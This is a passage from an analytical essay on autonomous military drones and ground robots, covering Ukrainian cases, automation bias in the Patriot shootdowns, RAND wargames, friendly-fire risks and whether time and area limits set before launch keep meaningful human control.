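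*Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (The Insider, 2026) says that the software had reportedly learned to recognize propane tanks, but that the drone failed to get around a building and never reached the tanks. Bondar called the attack the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians. Most of the evidence comes from Ukrainian officials and experts. Reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones, but their article does not show the one that killed the three people.

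Ukraine's former defense minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, says the country is running its own tests in occupied Crimea of systems that select targets independently. Ukrainian soldiers told Radio Europa Liberă in October 2026 that humans still made the decision to attack (*Ucraina testează drone bazate pe IA*, 2026), but this may be true only of their units and not of the Crimea tests.

All of these cases involve aircraft. The armed ground robots in Ukrainian assaults have so far had human operators, and difficult terrain may be as much the reason as any rule. Even the latest machine vision struggles with the churned-up ground between the two armies, though Robert Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense research organization, told Noone that Ukraine would "probably crack the problem at scale".

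### People who trust the machine

Even with a working link and enough time, operators may approve whatever the software proposes. Psychologists call this automation bias. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) cites flight-simulator experiments in which people using a very good but imperfect automated aid made mistakes that people without one avoided. They missed problems the aid failed to report, and followed its advice even when their instruments showed it was wrong.

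*In Automation We Trust* (2020) reviews evidence that automated advice can make analysts abandon a correct judgment. It also describes research in which one bad recommendation reduced trust more than a good one increased it. Operators who have just seen the software make a mistake may therefore reject good advice, which in an assault could leave an enemy gun firing.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) tested whether 9,000 adults in nine countries would follow advice from a person or an AI when identifying aircraft. Those who knew least about AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this overreliance leveled off among those who knew the most. This suggests that a short course on the software could leave operators more trusting of it than no course would. But the participants were ordinary adults answering a survey, and trained soldiers under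 fire may behave differently.

Suppose the software in the 100-drone attack is right 95 percent of the time, so five of its proposed targets are wrong. If the operators catch four of these errors, one wrong attack goes ahead, but if they catch only one, four do. Each operator reviews ten proposals, and the chance that all ten are correct is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. Most operators would therefore be shown no wrong targets during the attack, and would have even less reason to check carefully the next time.

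The Patriot, an American air-defense missile system, killed three allied airmen during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. On March 23, a Patriot's computer classified a British Tornado returning to Kuwait as a missile aimed at the Patriot's radar. The Patriot's crew had about a minute to decide, and fired. On April 2, Patriots shot down a US Navy Hornet after mistaking it for a ballistic missile. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* reports that Army investigators found that automation bias was a factor in the shootdowns.

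Bias was one of several causes. The Tornado's identification signal probably failed, and the battery lacked some of the communications that might have warned its crew. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found in 2005 that the Army had trained Patriot crews to trust the software. That made some sense for a heavy missile attack, which would leave little time to think, but in Iraq coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while Patriots engaged only nine Iraqi missiles. If the software mistook one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, and nearly a third of its alarms would be false.

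The Patriots had human crews, but that was not enough to prevent these deaths. An operator needs an independent way to check the computer, such as a second sensor or a call to the unit that would know, and both take time and a working link.

### RAND's tactical wargame

Commanders may prefer autonomous machines even if operators are good at their jobs. In *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020) ran two tabletop games between roughly company-sized American and Russian forces (100 to 200 soldiers). The rules covered remotely operated and fully autonomous combat vehicles, and accounted for jamming.

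The enemy could easily exploit the disadvantages of the remotely operated vehicles. Each control vehicle could run only two of them, so the American side could not mass them against a Russian position, according to a passage from the RAND report quoted by DVIDS, the US military's media service. The autonomous vehicles could move into position and attack without waiting for an operator. Players used their robots as armed scouts and often as bait, which is close to what the US Army now wants from robots at first contact.

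This is good evidence that remote control is a real tactical disadvantage, but weak evidence that autonomous vehicles would do better in combat, because the autonomous vehicles in the games "never failed to do what the players wanted". Real software will sometimes fail, and a tabletop game contains only the failures that its designers write into the rules. Two games are also too few to show how often either kind of vehicle would win. The players discussed which limitations engineers would have to fix before commanders would accept such machines.

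Practice may restore some of the control people lose when they direct many machines at once. In an earlier US Army wargame, a captain named Belanger led a platoon of soldiers with ground and air robots. He told Breaking Defense (2019) that this was much more complicated than leading ordinary infantry. But by about the second or third run with the most advanced systems, the players could coordinate one assault and had found ways to keep a person more involved. Belanger wondered whether the job was too hard for a new lieutenant, who would normally lead a platoon. Using more experienced leaders is one way to keep control without better software, but armies have a limited number of them.

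### New friction casualties

Robots in front should reduce friction casualties overall, but autonomous weapons can also kill their own side in ways that remote control might prevent.

Suppose a commander lets drones attack anyone in a trench for 20 minutes, after which infantry will go in. After 12 minutes the trench falls silent, and the infantry's leader, lying in the open under shellfire, decides not to wait. For the next eight minutes, any drone still searching the trench may attack the soldiers who have just captured it. If the drones were remotely controlled, a radio call to their operators could stop the attack, but nobody can call off drones that have no link.

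Software that can recognize the type of target may not be enough either. Ukraine and Russia both use tanks and troop carriers of Soviet design, so identifying a tank as a T-72 does not show which side it belongs to. Crews can paint markings on their vehicles, but mud and smoke hide the markings.

Software mistakes also tend to come all at once. Suppose 100 operators each have a 2 percent chance of mistaking a friendly vehicle for an enemy one in each assault. There will be two mistakes per assault on average, and commanders will soon learn to guard against them. Now suppose 100 autonomous drones share the same software, and in 2 percent of assaults the light or the weather makes all of them misidentify friendly vehicles. The average is still two mistakes per assault, but 98 percent of assaults have no such mistakes, and in the rest every drone may attack its own side. An army that ran 30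 exercises would have a 55 percent chance of never seeing the problem.

### Limits set before launch

Some controls work without a communications link after launch. An officer can decide when the attack begins, limit its area, length and types of target, and require the machine to shut down afterward. Most proposals for meaningful human control already include limits like these, but it is unclear whether they are enough when nobody can watch or intervene.

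Short time limits help a great deal. With a limit of 20 minutes, an officer has to know who is within about 1.7 kilometers of the target area to be sure that no civilian walks into it. With a limit of five minutes, the distance is about 420 meters, and the surrounding area to check is up to 16 times smaller.

A time limit needs only a clock, so jamming should not affect it. A geographic limit is less dependable because the machine has to determine its position. Ukraine's defense ministry says that jamming disrupts satellite navigation and that its drones compare the ground with stored images instead. If a drone gets its position wrong, it may attack outside the approved area without its software registering a violation. Automatic shutdown has a similar weakness. A machine that shuts down with explosives aboard also remains dangerous to whoever finds it.

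The argument that these limits are enough starts with a comparison to artillery. Nobody can call back a shell, but most people would say the officer who ordered the shot controlled it, because the officer chose the target, the place and the moment. A drone that may attack only armored vehicles, in one empty field, in the next five minutes, is not very different. An operator who had 30 seconds to decide and was used to trusting the software would add little control. Fatigue and fear also don't weaken the limits, and it is clear who set them.

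This argument is strong for vehicles in unpopulated terrain. As the approved attack area grows, the argument gets weaker and the objection from dignity gets stronger, because an officer who approves one square kilometer for an hour makes a much vaguer decision than one who aims a gun.

The main argument that the limits are not enough is that people's status can change after launch. A soldier who was a lawful target when the drone took off may be wounded or surrendering when it arrives. Limits on place and time don't address this, and a limit on target type helps only if it excludes people. Even a rule that allows attacks only on vehicles would not protect a crew climbing out of a damaged tank with their hands up.

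The attack in Zaporizhzhia had most of these limits. A person chose the gas station and launched the drone, and the software searched for one type of object, but three civilians still died. Much of the blame belongs to whoever chose a gas station in a city, and a piloted drone sent to the same place might have killed just as many people. But a pilot with a working link could have seen the building in the way, and anyone near it, and turned the drone aside. The case shows that limits cannot make up for a reckless choice of target, but it is much weaker evidence of how they would work in an army that chose its targets carefully.

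Limits can also loosen during a war. If drones keep shutting down without finding anything, a commander will be tempted to double the area or time they are allowed to search, and nobody outside the unit may notice. Even without a link to the drones, armies could require a senior officer to approve wider limits and keep a record of every change.

Limits set before launch are probably enough for a brief attack on clearly military equipment where an officer has good reason to think there are no civilians, but they are not enough for a machine that hunts people along a trench, because nobody could accept a surrender. A robot that loses its link on the way to a trench could still clear mines or draw fire, then stop short and hold its fire until an operator reconnects or infantry arrives. The attackers would lose time and perhaps the robot, and some soldiers might die if they had to go forward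 to finish the job.
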